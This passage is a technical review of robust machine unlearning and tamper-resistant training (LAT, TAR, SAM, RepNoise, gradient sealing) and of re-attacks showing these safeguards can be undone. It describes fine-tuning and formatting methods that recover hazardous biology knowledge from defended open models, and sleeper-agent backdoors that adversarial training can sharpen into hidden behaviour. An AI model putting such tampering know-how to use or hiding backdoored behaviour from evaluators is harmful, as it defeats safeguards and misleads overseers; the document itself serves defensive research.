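These large improvements came without any search for the trigger. An adversary that works on activations can imitate a trigger's effect inside the model even when the words that cause it are unknown. But the triggers still lowered the scores by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so LAT had weakened these backdoors without entirely removing their effect. Sheshadri and colleagues describe their results as supporting, but not confirming, the hypothesis that LAT removes the parts of a network responsible for unwanted behaviour.

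### Latent adversarial unlearning and later methods

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, built a similar method called latent adversarial unlearning. They reasoned that any adversarial prompt must act by changing the model's activations, so a model that withstands changed activations should also withstand adversarial prompts. Their adversary added a vector of limited length to the activations in the fourth layer and optimized it over six inner steps. They combined the method with gradient ascent and NPO to make AdvGA and AdvNPO.

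They tested these methods on RWKU, a benchmark in which models have to forget well-known people. It scores answers by how much wording they share with the correct ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 76.9 on the forget questions before unlearning, 40.3 after NPO and 15.5 after AdvNPO. On questions about related facts that the model was supposed to keep, it scored 87.6, 75.1 and 63.3. The adversary lowered the score by a further 24.8 points on the forget questions and 11.8 on the related ones. The tradeoff was worse for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the adversary lowered the two scores by 22.2 and 17.1 points.

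Yuan and colleagues then used a computer search to find strings that brought forgotten answers back when added to the questions. These strings raised the scores of ordinary NPO models about twice as much as those of AdvNPO models. This is evidence that AdvNPO defends better against adversarial prompts, but the attack didn't change the models' weights, so it didn't test whether fine-tuning would bring the answers back.

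Later work has focused on how the adversary damages the model's other abilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AGTAO* that attacking a model early in unlearning, when its weights are changing quickly, can make training unstable and ruin the model. Their method therefore starts with ordinary unlearning and introduces the adversary only when the gradient is small. It also adds a penalty when the forget and retain losses pull the weights in opposing directions.

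On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, AGTAO scored 25.3% and LAT 26.4%, both close to chance. On MMLU's harmless questions about computer security, the original model scored 65%, LAT 46% and AGTAO 68%. Training against an adversary therefore doesn't have to destroy knowledge of related subjects.

The results on TOFU's fictional authors are less reassuring. On a measure that combines memorisation with how easily the facts can be extracted, a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.29, while models trained with LAT and AGTAO scored 0.05 and 0.01. Both show less knowledge than a model that never learned the facts, so they are probably suppressing answers, whatever other changes training made to their weights.

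### Random noise instead of a worst case

Searching for the worst δ requires several extra passes through the model at every training step. Generating random noise takes almost no compute, so if it worked equally well, developers could skip the search.

Random noise should be a much weaker attack than a perturbation chosen to do the most damage. A small change δ to the activations changes the loss by about δ·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The worst δ of length ε points along the gradient and changes the loss by about ε‖∇L‖. A random δ of the same length is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so in n dimensions its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √n. The activations for each word in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the factor is 64. Random changes are also as likely to hide the answer as to reveal it, so these effects cancel out on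 average, leaving a smaller effect that depends on how the loss curves.

Yuan and colleagues nevertheless found that noise alone helps. When their adversary took no inner steps, leaving δ at its random starting value, the model showed less of the forgotten knowledge than after ordinary unlearning. A few inner steps improved the result further, but too many made it worse again. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from noise and part from the search. This comparison used a single unlearned model and measured only its answers to questions, so it doesn't show whether noise makes relearning harder.

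*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which instead uses noise to stop unlearned models from failing on harmless questions that happen to mention a forbidden subject. Replacing one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2" lowered an RMU model's accuracy from 56.8% to 47.3%. RNA adds noise to the reference model's activations on retain texts and trains the unlearned model to match the noisy activations. With RNA, accuracy on the altered questions was 52.3%.

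Dang and colleagues state that RNA does not erase knowledge. Models trained with it appeared to relearn faster than other unlearned models, perhaps because the noise smooths the loss and makes fine-tuning easier. RNA is therefore not a less compute-intensive replacement for LAT, which perturbs the forget texts. A fair comparison would train one model with random perturbations on the forget texts and another with worst-case perturbations of the same size, then fine-tune both.

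### Image generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and an image network uses them to predict the noise to remove. To erase a concept, the unlearning method ESD trains the model to predict

e(no prompt) − η·[e(concept) − e(no prompt)]

where e is the original model's prediction and η is a positive constant. The term in brackets is the concept's effect on the picture, so the new model moves away from the concept when a prompt asks for it.

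Small changes to the prompt can still bring the concept back. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore trained against an adversary that changes a few tokens of the forbidden prompt to make the unlearned model's prediction match the original model's prediction for the forbidden prompt. The outer loop then applies the ESD loss to the altered prompt.

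Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Stable Diffusion v1.4 to stop producing nudity. A prompt attack succeeded in 73.2% of attempts after ordinary ESD and in 43.5% after adversarial training. But adversarial training also worsened image quality, raising FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, from 18.2 to 26.5. The original model's FID was 16.7. Their full method, AdvUnlearn, adds a retain term that keeps the model's predictions for harmless prompts close to the original ones.

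AdvUnlearn worked better when it was applied to the text encoder instead of the image network. The trained encoder can also protect other diffusion models that use it in place of their own. But training only the encoder doesn't remove the concept from the whole system. The image network can still draw everything it could before, and anyone who has the weights can put the original encoder back.

### Residual knowledge in image classifiers

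Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, studied a related weakness in image classifiers. A classifier may no longer recognise a photograph it has unlearned, yet still recognise slightly altered copies. Some recognition is to be expected, because a classifier that never saw the photograph would also get many of the copies right. They therefore define

residual knowledge = P(unlearned classifier recognises a copy) / P(retrained classifier recognises a copy)

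for random alterations below a certain size. If the unlearned classifier recognises 45% of the copies and the retrained one 30%, the ratio is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that traces of the photograph remain. With alterations too small to notice, more than 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10 still showed residual knowledge.

Hsu and colleagues argue that this problem is unavoidable in high dimensions. Their proof treats images as points on a sphere and assumes that the unlearned and retrained classifiers disagree on at least half of it. In high dimensions, nearly every point on a sphere is very close to any region that covers at least half of it, so nearly every image is a short distance from one on which the two classifiers disagree.

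The theorem guarantees less than this suggests. Suppose that the unlearning procedure makes any outcome at most e^a times as likely as retraining would, plus an extra probability b, and that the same holds in the other direction. For images with many pixels, the theorem puts the probability of nearby disagreement at no less than about

2b / (1 − e^−a).

With a = 1 and b = 0.00001, this is only 0.003%, and it is zero when unlearning is exact. The classifiers can also disagree because the retrained one recognises a copy and the unlearned one doesn't, which is the opposite of residual knowledge. The experiments are stronger evidence that the problem matters in practice.

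To reduce residual knowledge, Hsu and colleagues developed RURK, which minimizes

loss on retain images − λ·(loss on altered copies of forget images).

An adversary can search for altered copies of the images that the classifier still recognises, or the developer can save time by altering the images at random. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 after unlearning half the images in one class. NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference, uses a similar loss but no altered copies. The last column gives the number of passes through the data needed to relearn the forgotten images.

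| Method | Error on forgotten images | Test accuracy | Passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the images | 9.5% | 93.3% | 17.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 14.0% | 92.0% | 1.0 |
| RURK | 14.6% | 92.6% | more than 30 |

Training on altered copies affected relearning a lot but hardly changed the other two measures. But RURK took longer to relearn the images than a network that had never seen them, so part of the delay must come from an obstacle to training. On a smaller dataset with five classes, RURK relearned the images in 2.0 passes, while the retrained network needed 3.3 to learn them for the first time. Hsu and colleagues point out that a developer normally has no retrained classifier to use as a target. Developers can therefore use RURK to reduce residual knowledge, but they can't tell when to stop.

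*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) also uses adversarial images, but only as training data. It fine-tunes a classifier on altered copies of images, each labeled with the wrong class the classifier already predicts for it, which lowers the classifier's confidence on the originals.

### What happened to sleeper agents

Training against adversarial inputs can also make a hidden behaviour harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. One such model behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoors and could strengthen them, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly.

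This can happen when the inner loop finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. Suppose a model misbehaves on prompts that clearly place it in 2024 and also on a few that only hint at the date. If the adversary finds only the prompts that hint at the date, the outer loop penalises harmful answers to those prompts. The model could lose the harmful behaviour altogether, but it can reduce the loss equally well by misbehaving only when the date is clear. A developer who then sees no harmful answers may wrongly conclude that the behaviour has gone.

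Some unlearned models suppress knowledge only when they recognise the forbidden subject, so they reveal it when they fail to recognise the subject. For example, an adversary might find that a model answers a forbidden question when it is asked in Hindi. Training on that question could remove the answer from the model, but it could also just teach the model to recognise the subject in Hindi, in which case the model would resist more prompts but still contain the same facts.

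### When training removes the knowledge

One important condition is where the perturbation enters. In the gate example, the adversary could reopen a gate that stood between the input and the output, and training had to reduce the knowledge k itself. Suppose instead that the adversary can only add to the signal that k produces, before it reaches the gate:

y = g·(k + δ), with |δ| ≤ 1.

The worst-case loss is ½g²(k + 1)², which training can bring to zero by closing the gate. Starting from g = 0.5 and k = 2, gradient flow keeps (k + 1)² − g² at 9 − 0.25 = 8.75, so k ends at √8.75 − 1, or about 1.96. Without any adversary, k ended at 1.94. This adversary makes the gate close sooner and keeps slightly more of the knowledge intact behind it.

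Something similar may happen in language models. A perturbation in an early layer can restore a normal representation of the question before later layers look up the answer, so those later layers have to change. When a perturbation enters near the output, the model may already have computed the answer, and the easiest response is to suppress that answer more strongly. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that their method worked best in early layers after the first and had almost no benefit in late ones. However, they attribute this to early perturbations affecting the output more, and they did not check where the knowledge was stored.

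Training must also be able to change the weights that hold the knowledge. If RMU with LAT still changes only three neighbouring layers, facts stored in later layers will remain, however strong the adversary is.

The size limit ε is also hard to set. If it is too large, the perturbation can supply an answer that isn't stored in the model. Picking out one word from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, and a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more than that. The inner loop uses the forbidden text to calculate a separate δ for each example, so δ may simply encode the next word. The outer loop would then train the later layers to ignore the encoded word, which doesn't remove the knowledge stored in them and may damage harmless abilities. If ε is too small, the adversary can't get past the block.

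Using the same δ for many facts could avoid this problem, since one vector could not contain all the answers. That vector could still undo a block that the facts share, as deleting one direction from the activations did in several unlearned models. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that such universal perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind unwanted outputs. But universal perturbations would probably miss blocks that affect only one fact.

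Withstanding every perturbation within the limit shows only that a model is robust with its current weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights and can make the removed knowledge recoverable in ways that no small change to the activations would have revealed. The unlearning method in *BLADE* (2026) held up well on TOFU against paraphrased questions, jailbreaks and computer-generated suffixes, but its performance degraded when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget set. To resist that attack, a developer can train against an adversary that changes the weights.

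## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it, so some developers simulate fine-tuning attacks during training. They fine-tune a copy of the model on forbidden material, measure how much of the removed knowledge returns, and adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less. The simulated attack changes the model's weights, as a real attacker would, and not just the prompt or activations.

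### Self-destructing models

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed models that are easy to adapt to desired tasks but hard to adapt to harmful ones. Its algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), builds on meta-learning, which usually looks for starting weights that give good results after a few training steps. MLAC instead looks for starting weights that give bad results on the harmful task even after training on it. The inner loop trains on that task for several steps, as an attacker would, and the outer loop changes the starting weights to raise the attacker's final loss.

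In a test of MLAC on a small version of BERT, the desired task was predicting a person's profession and the harmful task was predicting their gender. MLAC largely prevented the model from learning to predict gender without harming its performance on professions. Gradient reversal alone failed because an attacker who fine-tunes the model can also change the encoder.

Henderson and colleagues compared the resources the attacker needed with those needed to train a randomly initialised model, which are the most any defence can force an attacker to use. The comparison measures how hard the task is to learn, not whether the weights contain anything useful for it.

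### The TAR algorithm

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar method for large language models, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It assumes an attacker who has the weights but only enough computing power for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning.

TAR starts with an initial safeguard that suppresses the knowledge in the ordinary way. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own fixed random vector and trains the activations in every layer to line up with these vectors on hazardous text. The adversarial phase follows, with 750 outer steps. Each one goes as follows:

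1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps. The attack comes from a set of six, which differ in their text and learning rate.
2. At intervals along the way, such as every fourth step, measure a loss on hazardous text that the attack did not use, and add up the gradients.
3. Calculate the gradient of a retain loss at θ.
4. Discard the copy and update θ with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

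Measuring the loss at several points during one long attack lets it stand in for many attacks of different lengths. The retain loss combines the ordinary loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the adversarial phase.

In the second step, TAR maximizes the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which is highest when all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. It uses entropy because, when it instead used the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, as in MLAC, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones. Maximizing entropy eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

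The gradient in the second step needs an approximation. If the attack changes the weights by Δ, the attacked weights are θ′ = θ + Δ(θ), and the exact gradient is

∇L(θ′) + (∂Δ/∂θ)ᵀ·∇L(θ′).

The second term describes how a change in the starting weights would alter the attack. Calculating it requires differentiating through up to 64 training steps of a model with 8 billion weights. TAR leaves this term out, computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the original ones. In effect, this assumes that the attacker would make the same changes from slightly different starting weights.

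TAR still requires a lot of computation. Its 750 outer steps contain 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. Measuring the loss at every fourth fine-tuning step and computing one retain gradient per outer step brings the total to about 60,000 gradient calculations. Training ran on eight A100 processors, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation required as an obstacle to using TAR on larger models.

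TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, averaged over the attacks, and accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects before any attack.

| Subject and method | Unrelated subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
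| Biosecurity, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

These attacks undid most of RMU's effect but little of TAR's. The adversarial phase accounted for the difference, since biosecurity accuracy returned to 61.6% with the initial safeguard alone. A version of MLAC adapted to language models reached 50.6% after the attacks. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Reducing the tamper-resistance gradient to a quarter of its weight in the biosecurity experiment restored accuracy on those subjects to 62.5%, but also raised WMDP accuracy after the attacks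 to 39.9%.

The averages understate the risk, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR's protection also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated. Two of the test attacks combined fine-tuning on harmless text with fine-tuning on hazardous text. These two raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7% when the simulated attacks included nothing similar, compared with 29.7% when they included a similar attack.

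### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replaced the simulated fine-tuning run with a single small change to the weights. If F is the forget loss and R the retain loss, their method solves

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, of F(θ + δ) ] + λ·R(θ).

This is the same problem as adversarial training for images, except that δ changes the weights instead of the image. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help models generalise to new data, also solves this problem.

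The inner search takes one step. To a linear approximation, the worst change again points along the gradient:

δ* = ρ·∇F / ‖∇F‖.

Substituting this into the loss gives approximately

F(θ) + ρ·‖∇F(θ)‖.

SAM therefore penalises the steepness of the forget loss as well as its value. Each training step calculates the gradient of the forget loss at θ, moves the weights by δ*, calculates the gradient again, and applies this second gradient, together with the retain gradient, to the original weights.

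This takes three gradient calculations per step instead of two. Fan and colleagues ran 125 steps, for a total of 375 calculations, less than a hundredth of TAR's total. The comparison is rough because the size of each calculation also depends on how much text it uses.

The table shows Zephyr-7B-β's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after fine-tuning on a few texts from the forget set. The random noise method averages the loss over three random changes to the weights instead of searching for the worst one.

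| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with random noise | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference with SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 56% | 47% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
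| RMU with SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

SAM made NPO and gradient difference clearly more resistant to fine-tuning while barely reducing general ability. Random noise gave more than half of SAM's benefit against the weakest attack but little against an attack that made three passes through the data, so searching for a worst case mattered more against longer attacks. SAM helped RMU only slightly. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to the fact that it changes three layers while the attacker can change all 32.

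However, 60 texts were enough to bring even the best model more than three quarters of the way back to the original model's score of about 64%. SAM also did little to protect a model that had unlearned BBC news articles. After relearning, its score for reproducing the articles word for word was 51.5, compared with 56.6 without SAM and 58.3 before unlearning. These attacks are far shorter than the ones TAR withstood. The papers used different models and attacks, so their accuracies can't be compared directly, but nothing in these results suggests that SAM, which uses much less compute, matches TAR's resistance.

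### Small changes and long runs

The limit in these experiments was ρ = 0.01, measured across all the weights together. Fine-tuning moves a model much further. In its first step, the common optimizer AdamW changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate. At a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which many of TAR's test attacks used, the total distance in a model with 7 billion weights is

2 × 10⁻⁵ × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7,

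or about 170 times the limit. SAM's perturbation makes up for some of this by pointing in the most damaging direction, but the linear approximation behind it describes only the immediate neighbourhood. A larger limit isn't a simple remedy. On the Harry Potter books, raising ρ to 0.1 cut the model's score on knowledge it should have kept from 35.5 to 23.9.

In the toy network with one gate, y = g·k, ordinary training reduces the output by 99% in about 1.2 units of time and leaves k near 1.94. An adversary that can move the weights only a small distance ρ keeps reopening the gate slightly, so training continues to reduce k, but only at a rate of ρ²k. With ρ = 0.01, halving k would take about 7,000 units of time. Training against this adversary would eventually remove the knowledge, but it would normally be stopped long before then.

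A second gate makes the problem worse. If y = h·g·k and both gates are closed, the worst weight change of length 0.01 produces an output of only about 0.0001, so training has almost nothing to correct, but fine-tuning can still open both gates. Starting from h = g = 0.01 and k = 1.94, an attacker gets the output halfway to 1 in about 2.2 units, compared with about 99 when all three weights start at 0.01. Simulating a whole attack, as TAR does, can expose knowledge that small weight changes don't reveal.

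The length of the simulation matters for the same reason. Tamirisa and colleagues tried lengths from 8 to 64 steps, and with longer simulations the attacker's loss stayed high for longer in a real attack of 1,000 steps. TAR's simulated attackers train in the usual way, and TAR doesn't search for the worst attack of a given length. It therefore covers a much greater distance than SAM, but only along the paths those attackers take.

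### Resistance without an inner loop

Some methods try to make a model resist fine-tuning without repeatedly simulating it. Rosati and colleagues introduced one such method, representation noising (RepNoise), in 2024. It pushes the model's activations on harmful text toward random noise, which leaves less information for an attacker to recover. Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether models still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning. The RepNoise model gave harmful answers in 74.5% of cases, compared with 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. RepNoise used an older base model, so the comparison is indirect, but none of the three offered much protection.

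Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, wanted to stop models from acquiring knowledge they had never had. Their method exploits the activation function in many current models,

φ(u) = u / (1 + e^−u),

where u is the signal entering a neuron. Training changes the weights that produce u in proportion to the slope of φ. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0, about −0.05 at u = −4 and about −0.001 at u = −9, so a neuron with a very negative input hardly learns.

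Gradient sealing first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on examples of forbidden text and records which neurons' inputs rise most. It then trains the original model with a penalty, max(0, u − τ)², which pushes each chosen neuron's input u below a threshold τ on forbidden text. Other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal abilities. The method simulates fine-tuning only once, to choose the neurons, so training does not alternate between attack and defense.

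For the main test, the researchers trained models on 180 of TOFU's fictional authors and left out the other 20. The defence used ten facts about each missing author. The attacker then fine-tuned the model on either the same ten facts per author or ten different ones. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B after five passes through the attacker's data. The score is the average share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake.

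| Method | Attack on different facts | Attack on the same facts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| RMU | 16.2% | 15.9% |
| RepNoise | 16.7% | 14.9% |
| NPO | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| NPO with SAM | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| Gradient sealing | 12.4% | 8.3% |

Sealing did best against different facts, but the margins are small and come from single runs. In that setting, it gave no protection on the largest Qwen model (9 billion weights), which scored 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% with no defence. Fine-tuning can also undo much of the seal's effect. On a smaller Qwen model, sealing reduced the average size of the slope from 0.40 to 0.31, and ten passes of the attack raised it to 0.37. In a separate experiment, blocking all updates through the most sensitive 10% of neurons in each layer reduced learning by only 24%, so most of the learning did not depend on those neurons.

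Li and colleagues also report that sealing limited accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 34.1% after 125 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 35.7% for RepNoise and 38.5% for NPO with SAM. RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, but Fan and colleagues raised the accuracy of an RMU version of the same base model to 61% with 20 texts. Li and colleagues' attack was evidently too weak to distinguish strong defences from fragile ones.

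### Obstruction or removal

In the TOFU experiment, the undefended model had never learned about the missing authors, so the defenses had no knowledge of them to remove. NPO, SAM and sealing still made the facts about those authors harder to learn. A method can evidently lower an attacker's score by obstructing fine-tuning, without removing any information. When the same method is applied to a model that has the knowledge, a low score after an attack could result from either obstruction or removal.

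The toy network can show both. If g = 0, one training step of size η toward y = 1 raises the output by ηk². Reducing k from 1.94 to 0.01 makes that step nearly 40,000 times less effective, because there is almost nothing behind the gate. Now suppose that the gate passes only positive values:

y = max(0, g)·k.

In the second network, g = −1 and k = 1.94, so the output and the gradients for both weights are zero. Fine-tuning would never restore the output, but the network still contains all of the original knowledge, since setting g to 0.5 by hand would give an output of 0.97.

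Researchers don't always distinguish these cases. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used SAM to stop image-describing models from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. Training with SAM reduced the share of one model's captions containing such errors from 49.4% to 34.4%. Relearning on 140 examples raised it only to 34.6%, whereas with an earlier unlearning method it rose from 41.8% back up to 48.9%. Fang and colleagues call this robust erasure. But SAM directly penalises the slope that an attacker has to follow, so it should slow relearning whether or not any knowledge has been removed.

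The evidence from TAR points to obstruction, at least in part. During a fine-tuning attack on biology text, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, so the model typically gave the correct next token a probability below 0.1%. A model that had only lost its knowledge of biology would still know English and predict many ordinary words much better than that. When TAR resisted an attack, accuracy on unrelated subjects was also low afterward. This damage would make sense if the model breaks when someone trains it on a forbidden subject, but not if it only lacks knowledge of that subject. Training on economics, by contrast, raised accuracy on economics by 5 points. Shone and Dunlap's neuron analysis found extreme late suppression in a TAR model, which is also consistent with obstruction.

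A variant of TAR that omits the initial safeguard shows that tamper resistance doesn't require removing knowledge. Before any attack, the model still answered 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, well above chance. After fine-tuning attacks meant to restore the knowledge, its average was 35.5%, almost the same as for the full method. The attacks had made the model lose access to knowledge it had before.

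Several measurements can help to separate obstruction from removal:

- **Relearning in a never-trained model.** Slower learning in the defended model than in this one is a sign of obstruction, though the knowledge may also have gone.
- **Different ways of training.** An obstacle may stop one optimizer or learning rate and not another, while missing facts stay missing whichever one the attacker uses. TAR's resistance varied when attackers trained a small set of added weights instead of the model's own, and later tests found further weaknesses in both TAR and RepNoise.
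- **Changes without training.** Resetting neurons or deleting a direction from the activations can reveal knowledge behind an obstacle to gradient descent.
- **The held-out recovery test.** Failure on the facts in V is informative only if the model learned the facts in T. If fine-tuning failed on those too, it tested the obstacle and not the knowledge behind it.

None of these can prove removal in a large model. On a small scale, researchers could teach many networks different versions of the same random facts, apply TAR to all of them, and estimate how much information about those facts remains in the weights.

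### Whether a high cost is enough

A developer may not care whether training removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that attackers won't spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost, because they could then train their own model. Removal wouldn't stop an attacker with that much money either. If getting past an obstacle cost as much as learning the knowledge from scratch, the obstacle would give a developer much of the practical protection that removal offers.

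The experiments don't show that an attack requires anywhere near that much effort. The longest reported attack on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, and the attacker's loss became less predictable after 500. An attacker who used as much computation as TAR's own training could run about 60,000 steps. The effort required can also fall suddenly, because once someone finds a way to restore the knowledge, they can publish the method or the restored weights, and everyone else can get the knowledge with almost no effort. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance.

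Obstruction and removal also differ in what data the attacker needs. An attacker must already have the material to teach a model something it doesn't contain, but knowledge that is still in the weights may come back after training on harmless text or after a change to a few neurons. For dangerous biology, the information itself could be the hardest part to obtain. In that case, an attacker could get it from a model that only obstructs the knowledge, but not from one that lacks it.

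*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* considers suppression enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text under standard conditions, but requires true forgetting for hazardous knowledge. That requirement may be too strict for a model that stays on a company's servers, where the developer can monitor use and restrict fine-tuning. If the weights are public, the developer has to predict how much effort the best future attack will need.

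## Whether adversarially trained models withstand new attacks

Developers usually estimate how much effort an attack needs by attacking their own models, but outsiders often need far less. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of standard attacks for testing open models, cites a review of the field which reports that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences have held for only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. One likely reason is that developers tend to test a model with attacks similar to those they trained it against.

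### Repeating the attacks on TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked the public TAR and RepNoise models to see how much the reported results depended on details of the test. At the time, TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the published version of their paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

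Qi and colleagues first reran the developers' own attacks with the developers' code, changing only the order of the training texts, which they shuffled differently for each of five runs. TAR's developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 45%. For each attack, the best of the five runs exceeded 60%, compared with 71% for the original model. RepNoise is meant to stop a model from learning to answer harmful requests, but at two of the three learning rates, the best run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

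The developers' figures fell within the range of the new results, so they had reported real runs that happened to favour the defence. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a single test misses it 80% of the time, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attacks on both models also succeeded more reliably when run with a widely used training library instead of the developers' own programs. The RepNoise program had trained the attacker's copy to predict both the harmful answers and the padding that fills out short texts, which probably weakened the attack.

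Much of TAR's resistance seems to come from what happens in the first few steps of an attack. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were extremely large at the start and that the attacker's loss rose sharply. They suspected that this broke the model before it could relearn anything, so they began with smaller steps and reduced the step size again later. The loss then fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy.

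A model with a single weight x shows how such an obstacle works. If the attacker's loss is ½c·x², plain gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by

1 − η·c

at every step. With c = 50 and η = 0.1, the factor is −4, so after five steps the weight is 1,024 times as far from its target as before. With η = 0.01, the factor is 0.5, and five steps bring the weight 32 times closer. A steep loss can therefore defeat an attacker at one learning rate and offer no resistance at a tenth of it. The attacks on TAR used AdamW, which rescales gradients, so huge gradients need not have produced huge steps. But an ordinary step can also do damage where the loss is very steep, and smaller steps help in either case.

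Averaging results across attacks made TAR look safer than it was. Of the 28 attacks in the version that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, which TAR's developers had reported largely broke the defence. If two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 27%, the average would be about 30%.

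These results show that TAR's resistance was fragile, but not that the knowledge had survived. The attacks trained the model on about 6,000 biology texts at least five times, so it may have learned some of the answers from them. The first public version of the TAR model provides better evidence that the knowledge survived. It scored 24.0% on the biology questions in the standard format, and 39.8% when the researchers added the marker for the start of a text. When they presented the questions as a chat and read the model's written answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, it scored above 45%. These gains involved no further training, so the model must already have had the knowledge.

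TAR's developers then found that the retain set included biology texts by mistake, so they removed them and released a second version, which no longer gave better answers in the chat format. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned this version on the retain set alone, it regained most of its accuracy. This benign relearning suggests that the model still contained the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than the change of format, because the retain set was large and they did not try the same attack on a never-trained model. Similarly, 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful requests again, though this result is more about refusal than about particular facts.

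The damage to other abilities was also greater than the original tests suggested. The table compares both TAR models with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Higher is better on the first three tests, and the last two measure how often a model complies with harmful requests.

| Test | Original | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
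| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR lowered the model's score by about 11 points on MMLU, which only requires choosing among four letters. The model often produced nonsense on mathematics problems, which it had to work out in writing. The second TAR model also gave garbled replies to many basic biology questions, and training it to withhold knowledge about weapons had weakened its refusal of other harmful requests.

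### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved each model at eight points during training, and added the second public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. Of their eleven attacks, five changed the prompt and six, which they call model tampering, changed the activations or the weights.

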